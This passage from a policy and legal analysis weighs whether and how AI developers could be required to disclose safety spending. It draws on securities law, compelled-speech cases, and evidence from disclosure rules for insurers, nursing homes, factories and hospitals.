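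The developer would answer that "AI safety," unlike a tonne of carbon dioxide, means different things at different companies. In the hypothetical budget divided under the Frascati criteria, only $135 million of the $300 million in safety work was safety R&D, and a developer could honestly publish either number. If investors can't compare the figures, the rule does little for them, and under *Central Hudson* the state has to show that the rule directly advances their interests. The developer might also say that a low number would make it look reckless, much as the conflict minerals statement implied guilt.

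I expect this duty would survive in the Ninth Circuit, but only narrowly. Nobody has shown that publishing safety spending makes AI safer, so the state would have no evidence comparable to the 7% to 8% fall in emissions. The closest evidence is the study of mine safety filings, which list violations rather than spending. The state would do better to rely on investors' need for information. It could try to show that developers mislead the public about safety, citing OpenAI's broken pledge of 20% of its computing power. After the climate ruling, though, a single broken promise probably wouldn't be enough.

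### A total under a statutory definition

Defining safety in the law would make the figures comparable, which would fix the main weakness of the first duty. But the developer could then object that the state is making it speak in official language, and *X Corp.* and the conflict minerals case both support that objection. A legislature might count work on political bias as safety, or leave out work on present-day harms, and a developer that disagreed would have to publish a number that misrepresents its priorities. The glyphosate ruling suggests that a court can reject a required statement, even a technically accurate one, if it gives a misleading picture of an unresolved dispute.

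But the state also prescribes the method for Scope 1 and 2, and the Ninth Circuit did not treat standardised measurement as an opinion. The difference is in what the heading "safety" implies. A law could avoid that word and require developers to report the cost of listed activities, such as testing for help with biological weapons, protecting model weights and paying outside evaluators. A developer could then add that it considers the list incomplete. The total would resemble an accounting entry, and requiring it would probably be the easiest of the three duties to defend.

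A disclosure rule would be harder to defend against a compelled-speech challenge if it covered joint costs, meaning spending that serves both safety and other purposes. If the law requires a developer to report the share of a training run whose "primary purpose" was safety, the developer has to characterise its own motives. A fixed measure, such as the hours of chip use on listed tests, avoids that.

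The developer's best remaining argument would be that the state could collect the figures in confidence and publish only industry totals, as the Census Bureau did. Totals would satisfy a legislature that wants statistics, but they wouldn't help an investor choose between two developers. The state also wouldn't have to choose the least restrictive rule, because the Supreme Court has applied *Central Hudson* since 1989 to require only a reasonable fit between a rule and its aim.

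### An explanation of why the sum is adequate

A law that made a developer explain why $400 million is enough would be highly vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge in the Ninth Circuit. The company would have to say how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe, how far spending would reduce that chance, and how much risk is acceptable. Those are predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject, which is how the court described the disclosures required by SB 261. In August 2024, the court also upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful material. A developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated would have to justify its spending on the assumption that it isn't.

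The government's best precedent is the Fifth Circuit's share buyback ruling, in which the court treated a company's reasons for spending its own money as facts. Other securities rules also require companies to give reasons. Since 2003, for example, a public company without a financial expert on its audit committee has had to explain why. On this view, a safety budget is a business decision like any other, and investors are entitled to know how management reached it.

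That argument works better for a narrower question, such as "Who set the budget, and what did they consider?", which the developer can answer by reporting what happened. To answer "Why is it adequate?", the developer has to accept that there is a right amount and defend its own figure against it. California's utilities have to explain why they spent less than their authorised budgets, but they are explaining a gap between two known numbers. A developer has only one number unless it has published a target of its own, in which case a law could require it to explain the difference.

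## Investor protection or public interest as the purpose of disclosure

A disclosure law's purpose affects what companies must disclose and when, as well as the law's chances in a First Amendment case. A law meant to protect investors requires companies to report facts that bear on the value of their shares, while one meant to serve the public interest gives people whom a company might harm a right to the facts even if the share price would not change. Until Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, securities law required it to publish almost nothing about its finances. A rule based on public risk would already have applied a month earlier, when its models were about as dangerous.

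| | Investor protection | Public interest |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies with publicly traded shares | Any company that could cause serious harm |
| Threshold | Importance to the company's value | Possible harm, or a fixed sum |
| Audience | Shareholders and possible buyers | The public, or a regulator acting for it |
| Who enforces | The SEC, and investors who lost money | A regulator or attorney general |

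Anyone can read a chemical company's annual report, but a neighbour of its plant generally can't sue over a false statement in it, because the main securities antifraud rule allows damages only for people who bought or sold the shares. Under California's frontier AI law, only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The mine safety rule combines investor protection with public interest, since it requires disclosure in filings meant for investors, whether or not the information is material to them.

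### The SEC's narrow reading of its powers

Schedule A of the Securities Act of 1933 lists 32 items that a company must disclose when it offers shares to the public, including its business, capital structure, directors' pay, and profit or loss. The Act also lets the SEC require other information that is necessary or appropriate "in the public interest or for the protection of investors". The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 has a similar list of 12 categories for companies that list on an exchange.

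In its 2026 proposal to withdraw the climate rule, the SEC argues that any new requirement must resemble the items Congress listed, all of which concern a company's business or finances. The 1934 Act requires the SEC to substitute information "of comparable character" if one of the Act's 12 categories doesn't suit some type of company. The SEC infers from this that Congress wanted additions to stay close to the original lists. It also notes that courts interpret "public interest" according to the purpose of the law that contains it. In securities law, it says, the phrase refers to well-functioning markets, not the general welfare.

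The SEC gives the example of Item 507 of Regulation S-K, which requires a company to name existing shareholders who are selling in an offering. Schedule A doesn't require this, but it does require disclosure of what large shareholders own and what the company will do with the money it raises. In the SEC's view, nothing in Schedule A is similarly related to greenhouse gas emissions.

The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, adds that the 1934 list covers only past results and existing legal arrangements. It argues that Congress left forecasts to investors, so the SEC could not use that list to make companies estimate the future effects of climate change. Both also rely on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for an agency rule of vast economic and political significance.

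The best argument for this reading is that it limits what the SEC can require. The SEC warns that it could otherwise require disclosure on "virtually any topic" that some investors find relevant. The worry has some basis, since more than 100 social matters were raised at its hearings in the 1970s. Control of the SEC changes with the presidency, and each new majority could add its own causes to company filings at shareholders' expense. *The SEC's Prudent Rescission of its Misguided Climate Disclosure Rule* (2026), by about 20 professors of law and finance, makes the related argument that the climate rule went beyond the SEC's traditional job of protecting investors.

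### Replies to the SEC

Dewey (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule*, replies for Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program that "such other information" is an open-ended grant of power and that the SEC has used it that way for decades. The agency updated its requirements on risk factors in the 1960s, environmental risks in the 1970s, management's discussion of results in the 1980s and executives' stock pay in the 1990s. None of these requirements has a direct counterpart in Schedule A. If the SEC's new reading is right, much of the current annual report may lack a firm legal basis, and the agency would find it harder to respond to new risks.

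The D.C. Circuit also said in the NRDC case that Congress had left further disclosure to the SEC's discretion. That helps Dewey's argument less than it once did, because since 2024 courts have had to find the best reading of a statute themselves, without deferring to the agency. But she points out that courts won't defer to the SEC's narrow reading either, and may distrust it because it departs from the statute's text and long practice.

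Dewey seems to be right that the SEC can go beyond the list. The words "of comparable character" apply to substitutes under the 1934 Act and don't appear in the 1933 Act's clause on additional information. The Heritage Foundation answers that courts often read a general phrase after a list as covering only similar things, which is a fair reason to require some connection with investing. Dewey also notes that courts have treated poor governance, lawbreaking and damage to reputation as material. Such facts usually matter to investors because they can cost the company money, so this disagreement with the SEC is smaller than it seems.

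The SEC expects companies to volunteer whatever else their investors want. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, replies that the SEC's earlier climate guidance added no new requirements and led many firms to publish vague boilerplate or nothing. In September 2026 the SEC also proposed eliminating the rule that requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Shareholders have used these proposals to ask for information that management did not want to give.

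A rule on AI safety spending would fit the SEC's narrow reading better than an emissions rule does, because last year's spending is a financial fact and requires no forecast. But that might not be enough, because the SEC now rejects its own requirement for a footnote on storm costs, which were also past and financial. Its reasons include that the requirement singled out one topic, applied to nearly every company and used low thresholds. A rule for AI developers alone would not apply to nearly every company, and the SEC acknowledges that it has sometimes tailored requirements to the risks of a particular industry.

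### The review of Regulation S-K

In January 2026, SEC chair Paul Atkins opened his review of the narrative disclosure rules with *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, and asked for comments by 13 April. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that in February an SEC official also invited comments on Regulation S-X, which governs the financial statements, and that Atkins and the official, like Uyeda, criticised "regulation by shaming". They would presumably object to a safety spending rule meant to make developers spend more.

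By July the SEC had received more than 100 letters. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy* (2026), Atkins said that information is material only if it helps investors evaluate financial returns. He also showed interest in a "materiality overlay", suggested by several law firms, that would let a company omit any Regulation S-K disclosure it considers immaterial. A developer could then leave out a safety figure even if a specific item required it, and readers would have to guess what the omission meant, as they do under Item 101.

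The SEC (2026) proposed changes to executive pay disclosure on 13 November. Most companies would report the pay of two executives instead of five or more, and the threshold for reporting an executive's perks would rise from $10,000 to $150,000. If the SEC adopts the changes in 2027, companies with calendar financial years would first have to follow them in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026). As of early December, the SEC appears to have neither proposed a general rewrite of Regulation S-K nor adopted an overlay.

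### Payments to governments under Section 1504

Under the narrow reading, Congress can still order disclosure for other purposes. In 2016 the SEC summarised its position since 1975 as allowing it to consider goals outside securities law where this would "further a specific congressional mandate". Congress had already given it such a mandate in Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act.

Section 1504 requires oil, gas and mining companies that file annual reports with the SEC to disclose, by project and by government, what they pay governments, including taxes, royalties, licence fees and bonuses. Its main purpose was to let citizens of resource-rich countries see how much money their governments received, so that they could ask where it went. The SEC set the reporting threshold at $100,000, so a company with $300 billion in sales must report a $150,000 payment for a drilling licence, which almost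 no investor would care about.

The SEC took three attempts to put the law into effect. It adopted its first rule in August 2012, and a federal judge vacated the rule in July 2013. He held that the SEC had wrongly thought the law required it to publish each company's full report, and had not justified refusing an exemption for countries that prohibit such disclosure.

The SEC adopted a second rule in June 2016, which again required each company to report publicly. Congress cancelled it in February 2017 under the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn a recent rule by simple majority and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. But Congress did not repeal Section 1504, so the SEC still had to write a rule.

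The third rule, adopted in December 2020, requires less detail. Suppose a company pays a government $40 million, $25 million and $10 million for three oil fields in the same province, each under its own contract. The 2016 rule would generally have required the company to report three projects, but the 2020 rule lets it report one project with payments of $75 million. People who live beside the third field then can't see how much their government received for it. The rule also exempts many smaller companies and limits companies' liability to investors for errors. The first reports arrived in 2024, fourteen years after Congress passed the law.

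The direct mandate settled whether the SEC could require these reports, and it remained in force under a Congress that disliked the result. It did less to protect details it left open, such as the meaning of "project".

### Double materiality in the European Union

The EU applies both purposes through "double materiality." Under its sustainability reporting rules, a company must report on a matter if the matter could have a material financial effect on the company or if the company has a material effect on people or the environment. The company judges its effect on others by how serious the harm is, how widespread it is and how hard it would be to remedy. If the harm has not happened yet, the company also considers how likely it is, but for possible human rights abuses, severity takes precedence over likelihood.

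Double materiality can lead to disclosure of spending. Under the first set of EU standards, adopted in 2023, a company that needs significant money for its action plan on a material matter must state how much it has allocated and relate the amount to its accounts. The sum doesn't have to be important to shareholders if the harm is important to others. The EU has since been simplifying the standards, and the Omnibus I Directive exempted most companies but kept double materiality.

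The principle's main weakness is that the company makes the assessment itself. A developer that thinks fears about AI are exaggerated could conclude that a catastrophe is too unlikely to report, and an auditor would have little basis for disagreeing. In his July speech, Atkins objected that double materiality has no standing in the relevant American case law. He is right, but Congress or a state could still write a similar test into a new law.

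### A $100 million cut in safety spending

Suppose an AI developer that makes $5 billion before tax cuts its spending on tests for dangerous capabilities from $150 million to $50 million. The $100 million saving is 2% of pre-tax profit, below the 5% rule of thumb, so the company could probably treat the cut as immaterial on size alone.

The Supreme Court said in *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), however, that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If the cut raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 20,000, and a catastrophe would make the $1 trillion company worthless and do $10 trillion of damage to everyone else, shareholders' expected loss is $50 million a year. That is half of what they save and a negligible share of the company's value. The expected loss to everyone else is $500 million a year.

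The cut therefore benefits shareholders and harms the public, because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. With these figures, shareholders gain if the cut raises the yearly risk by less than 1 in 10,000. But when losses to everyone are included, the expected losses exceed the savings if the cut raises the risk by more than about 1 in 110,000. A disclosure rule based only on the company's value can miss cuts that fall between these two thresholds, even if the company applies it honestly.

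Some investors would see the risk as financial anyway. If they think the cut raises the yearly chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, their expected loss is $10 billion, twice the company's annual profit, and they would want to know about the cut. Nobody can measure such probabilities well, so two reasonable investors could disagree about whether the same $100 million is material.

Diversified investors have another reason to care, because they also own shares in other companies that would be damaged. Suppose a pension fund holds 1% of every listed company, and $4 trillion of the $10 trillion in outside damage would fall on companies other than the developer. The fund's share of the saving is $1 million, but at the original risk of 1 in 20,000, its expected loss is $500,000 on the developer and $2 million on its other holdings. It should therefore oppose the cut purely to protect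 its returns. However, the SEC's 2026 proposal ties materiality to returns "from the disclosing company", which seems to exclude the $2 million.

Investor protection still has practical advantages as a purpose for AI disclosure rules. Shareholders can replace directors, sell their shares and sue if a company misleads them, whereas a member of the public who learns that a developer has cut its testing budget can do little except complain. SEC filings are also covered by an established system of audits and penalties. A public-interest rule needs a regulator or legislature willing to act on the figures.

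The best case for a public-interest rule is that people outside the company bear most of the possible loss, never agreed to it, and can't avoid it by selling shares. The SEC's fear of limitless disclosure applies less to such a rule if the legislature itself specifies the companies, activities and threshold. States can do this without the SEC, and their laws can cover private developers too. However, Dewey notes that the Trump administration has sought to override state AI disclosure laws, even as its SEC cites respect for the states as a reason to withdraw the climate rule.

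## What happens when spending, conduct or results are reported

A legislature writing a disclosure law has to decide whether companies should report their spending, their conduct or the resulting harm. Most of the nine regimes mix these measures or have no comparison group. Four other American rules, on health insurers, nursing homes, factories and hospitals, each rely mainly on one kind of figure, so their results are easier to interpret.

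### A spending minimum for health insurers

Since 2011, US health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of their premiums on medical care and on improving its quality, or 85% in the market for large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. It calculates the ratio separately for each state and part of the market:

(medical claims + quality improvement spending) ÷ (premiums − taxes and regulatory fees)

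Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums and pays $79 in claims, ignoring taxes and quality programmes. Its ratio is 79%, so it refunds $1 and has $20 left for administration and profit. It spends 50 cents of the $20 on staff who bargain with hospitals, and without them claims would be $80. Before the rule, spending that 50 cents saved the insurer $1. Under the rule, the insurer has to refund the $1 it saves. If it dismisses the staff, it still has $20 after claims and makes 50 cents more profit.

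Many insurers seem to have responded roughly this way. *Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) compared insurers whose ratios had been below the minimum before the rule with those that already complied. In the individual market, claims per person at the first group rose about 7% more than past trends and the other insurers' experience would predict, and 11% more in 2013. The estimate for employers' plans was 2%, but imprecise. The rule was meant to get insurers to meet the minimum by cutting premiums, but premiums were essentially unchanged by 2013.

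Insurers relabelled little of their spending. Cicala and colleagues found that accounting adjustments to claims, including quality spending, made a difference only about two percentage points larger at insurers that would otherwise have owed refunds than at other insurers. That may be because most claims are payments to outside doctors and hospitals, and such payments are hard to invent. A safety budget made up largely of a company's own staff time would be easier to relabel.

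It isn't clear from the data whether insurers spent the extra money on more generous cover or just on higher prices. Marone told the American Economic Association that some of the increase probably reduced what patients paid themselves. The rule set a minimum ratio as well as requiring disclosure, so its effects were probably larger than those of disclosure alone. But it shows that companies can meet a spending target by becoming less careful with money.

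### Nursing home staffing, before and after payroll records

Staffing is also an input, measured in hours instead of dollars. The federal government publishes staffing levels for US nursing homes and uses them in a five-star rating. Until 2018, according to California Healthline, the ratings relied on hours that homes reported themselves for the two weeks before an inspection, and homes could sometimes guess when inspectors would come. The government now uses daily payroll records.

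*Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski, 2019) compared the staffing that about 15,400 nursing homes reported with their payroll records. Seventy per cent had reported more staff than their payrolls showed, and the gap was largest at for-profit homes, according to the trade publication McKnight's account of the study, *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels*.

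The gap had two likely causes. The old figures were "rarely audited", so homes could overstate them. Homes also brought in more staff around inspections, and the payroll data show staffing rising and then returning to normal after the inspectors left, as Grabowski explains in Medical Xpress' *New data resource reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). Even an accurate figure would have misled families, because it covered an unusual fortnight. Using daily records, *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that staffing was about 17% lower at weekends, and 38% lower for registered nurses.

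Industry groups told McKnight's that the new payroll-based system may undercount hours because it deducts meal breaks and leaves out salaried staff's hours over 40 a week. But four-fifths of employees are paid by the hour, so unpaid overtime by salaried staff probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Payroll records are more reliable mainly because homes keep them to pay people, so a home that invents hours has to falsify its payroll as well.

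### Factory releases

The Toxics Release Inventory is a public register of outcomes. Congress created it after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, according to The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?*. Each year, factories and some other sites report how much of each listed chemical they released to air, water and land. Reported releases fell 54% between 1998 and 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025).

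There are several reasons to doubt that disclosure was as successful as this suggests. Plants report their own figures, and De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, found that EPA's air monitors did not always show the large reductions that plants reported. Researchers also lack a good comparison group, because plants that don't have to report leave no record of their releases. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, studied oil refineries and concluded that people overrate the register and underrate ordinary regulation of other pollutants, which probably also reduced toxic releases. She thought that if disclosure did lead refineries to clean up, it was most likely because state and local governments used the data.

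The choice of unit matters as well. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when states publicised the data, plants released fewer pounds of chemicals but the risk to health hardly changed. Cutting 100 tons of a mild solvent improves a plant's total far more than cutting one ton of a chemical a thousand times as toxic, although the second cut does ten times as much good.

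Disclosure may even have displaced other checks. Li (2019) found that regulators carried out significantly fewer regulatory activities at plants that reported to the register. If regulators did less because they were relying on public pressure, the net benefit of disclosure is smaller than it appears.

The evidence is better for a separate greenhouse gas reporting programme, because researchers could compare power plants that had to report with others that didn't. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* found that plants in the programme cut their carbon dioxide emission rates by 7%. But companies that also owned plants below the reporting threshold shifted emissions to them. Emission rates at those smaller plants rose by 25% to 60%, according to the Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants*.

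### Hospital report cards

Hospitals can improve their results by choosing their patients. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after heart bypass surgery in December 1990, and each surgeon's in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Statisticians adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. Death rates among bypass patients fell, and early studies credited the published rates with much better care.

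Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, doubted this because surgeons know more about a patient than any database records, and can turn away those likely to die. In an earlier survey they cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had responded to the report cards by accepting only healthier candidates. The researchers therefore studied elderly patients admitted with heart attacks from 1987 to 1994, including those who did not have surgery, because a hospital can hardly refuse someone having a heart attack.

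Compared with trends in other states, healthier heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania had more bypass operations, with little benefit. Sicker patients did worse, returning to hospital with heart failure more often (by about 2.3 percentage points on a base of 9.4%) and having more repeat heart attacks. Some evidence suggested that more of them died, but this depended on when the researchers assumed the report cards took effect. When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had bypass surgery, they found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point, much as earlier studies had. The published figure had improved largely because the patients were healthier.

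The report cards did some good. More of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating them. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) mentions a later study that found both patient selection and better care when report cards were public. Dranove and colleagues measured only the first few years, and say the long-run benefits could be large if weak surgeons stop operating or improve. They also suggest reporting results for everyone with an illness instead of only those who have an operation, which would make it harder to leave out the sickest.

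Death rates based on few operations can also mislead. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a true death rate of 3% will average three deaths a year, but has about an 8% chance of six or more in any given year through bad luck alone. One bad year could ruin a good surgeon's reputation, which gives surgeons another reason to avoid risky patients.

### When each measure works

A spending or staffing figure is useful for safety only if more spending or staff usually leads to less harm. That link can be weak even where it seems obvious. *Relationship between Nursing Home Staffing and Health Outcomes Revisited* describes earlier research in which higher staffing was associated with better care in some cases but not all. Similarly, conduct measures are useful only if the conduct they track reduces harm. A factory can carry out every required valve test and still explode if the tests miss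 the dangerous valves.

Reports of spending, conduct and results also all need records that someone else can check. The mine safety rule had an advantage because government inspectors wrote the citations. Both citations and injuries fell at the mines it covered. Nursing homes' staffing figures became more believable when they came from payrolls. Factories' releases of pollutants are harder to verify because the plant usually makes the first estimate.

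Outcome measures also require that the harm happen often enough to count. Suppose a careless chemical plant has a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophic explosion each year and a careful one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Over ten years, the careless plant has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careful one 99%. If you start out thinking a plant is equally likely to be either, ten years without an explosion should raise your confidence that it is the careful one only from 50% to about 52%. You would learn much more from a conduct measure. If the careful plant does 95% of its monthly valve tests and the careless one does 60%, you could usually tell them apart from a single year's records.

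Counts of smaller harms, such as leaks, can be a poor guide to the risk of an explosion, because routine releases and accidents can move in opposite directions. While releases in the toxics register were falling, chemical accidents that hurt or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years, according to Gross (2026), in *Chemical Accidents Are on the Rise as Trump Proposes Weakening Regulations*. Near misses are probably a better guide to disasters than routine pollution is, but a company that reports its own near misses can improve its record by looking less hard for them.

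The case for reporting inputs and conduct is stronger when the harm is rarer and more severe. It is stronger for AI catastrophes than for explosions, because there are few frontier developers and no long accident record from which to estimate the risk. Waiting until there had been enough catastrophes to count reliably would defeat the purpose of the rule.

### Spending and quality

One objection to disclosure is that spending doesn't measure quality. A developer could spend $400 million on safety research that finds nothing useful, while a rival with better researchers spends $100 million and finds a serious flaw. Nursing homes provide some evidence for this. *Understanding Nursing Home Spending And Staff Levels* (Bowblis, Brunt and colleagues, 2023) found that homes with more residents on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, spent a larger share of their revenue on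 nursing staff but had fewer staff hours per resident.

Differences in revenue could easily produce this result. Suppose one home receives $300 a day per resident and spends 40% of it, or $120, on nurses, while another receives $450 and spends a third, or $150. At $35 an hour, the first home can afford 3.4 hours of care per resident and the second 4.3, even though the first spends a larger share of its revenue. As with the EU's ratios, the denominator can affect the ratio as much as the spending does. Bowblis and colleagues conclude that a minimum spending share would not guarantee adequate staffing without other rules.

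I think the objection is right about comparisons between companies but goes too far if it means that spending figures are useless. A company can waste a large budget, but it can't run a big testing programme on almost nothing. A sudden cut at one company is also informative if prices and the company's definition of the spending haven't changed, because someone can ask which work stopped. Reporting units of work alongside dollars helps to answer that, as it did for PG&E's worn equipment, but someone still has to judge the quality of the work.

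The table compares the nine regimes with the four in this section. "Benchmark" means a standard for judging the reported figure, not a threshold that triggers reporting.

| Regime | What companies report | Who checks | Benchmark | Evidence of a real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental capital spending | Spending | SEC staff, occasionally | None | No sign that firms that disclosed improved more |
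| Climate footnote | Mostly storm costs and losses | Auditors, had it taken effect | None | None, never in force |
| Mine safety | Conduct and deaths | Government inspectors | Safety standards | Citations fell about 11% and injuries about 13%, though other causes may have contributed |
| Cybersecurity | Conduct and incidents | SEC staff, occasionally | None | None yet |
| Research and development | Spending | Auditors for the accounts | None | Accounting changes probably affected research at some firms |
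| Pollution abatement survey | Spending | Census Bureau; engineers at 18 plants | None | Not tested; answers were confidential |
| Nuclear decommissioning funds | Money set aside | NRC, with trustees' records | Minimum from a formula | Funds grew, but the law also required funding |
| California utilities | Spending and some units of work | Commission staff | Authorised budget | Not tested; some shortfalls persisted |
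| EU Taxonomy | Shares of turnover and spending | Varies; outside the audited accounts | Technical criteria, but no required share | Green investment rose, with no comparison group |
| Health insurance ratio | Spending | Federal regulator | 80% or 85% of premiums | Claims rose about 7% for individual customers; premiums did not fall |
| Nursing home staffing | Staff hours | Federal regulator, with payroll records | Expected staffing for residents' needs | More accurate figures; effect on care not shown |
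| Toxics Release Inventory | Outcomes | EPA, but plants make the estimates | None | Reported releases fell 54% from 1998 to 2023; cause disputed |
| Hospital report cards | Outcomes | State agencies | Expected deaths, given patients' illness | More surgery for healthier patients; worse results for sicker ones |
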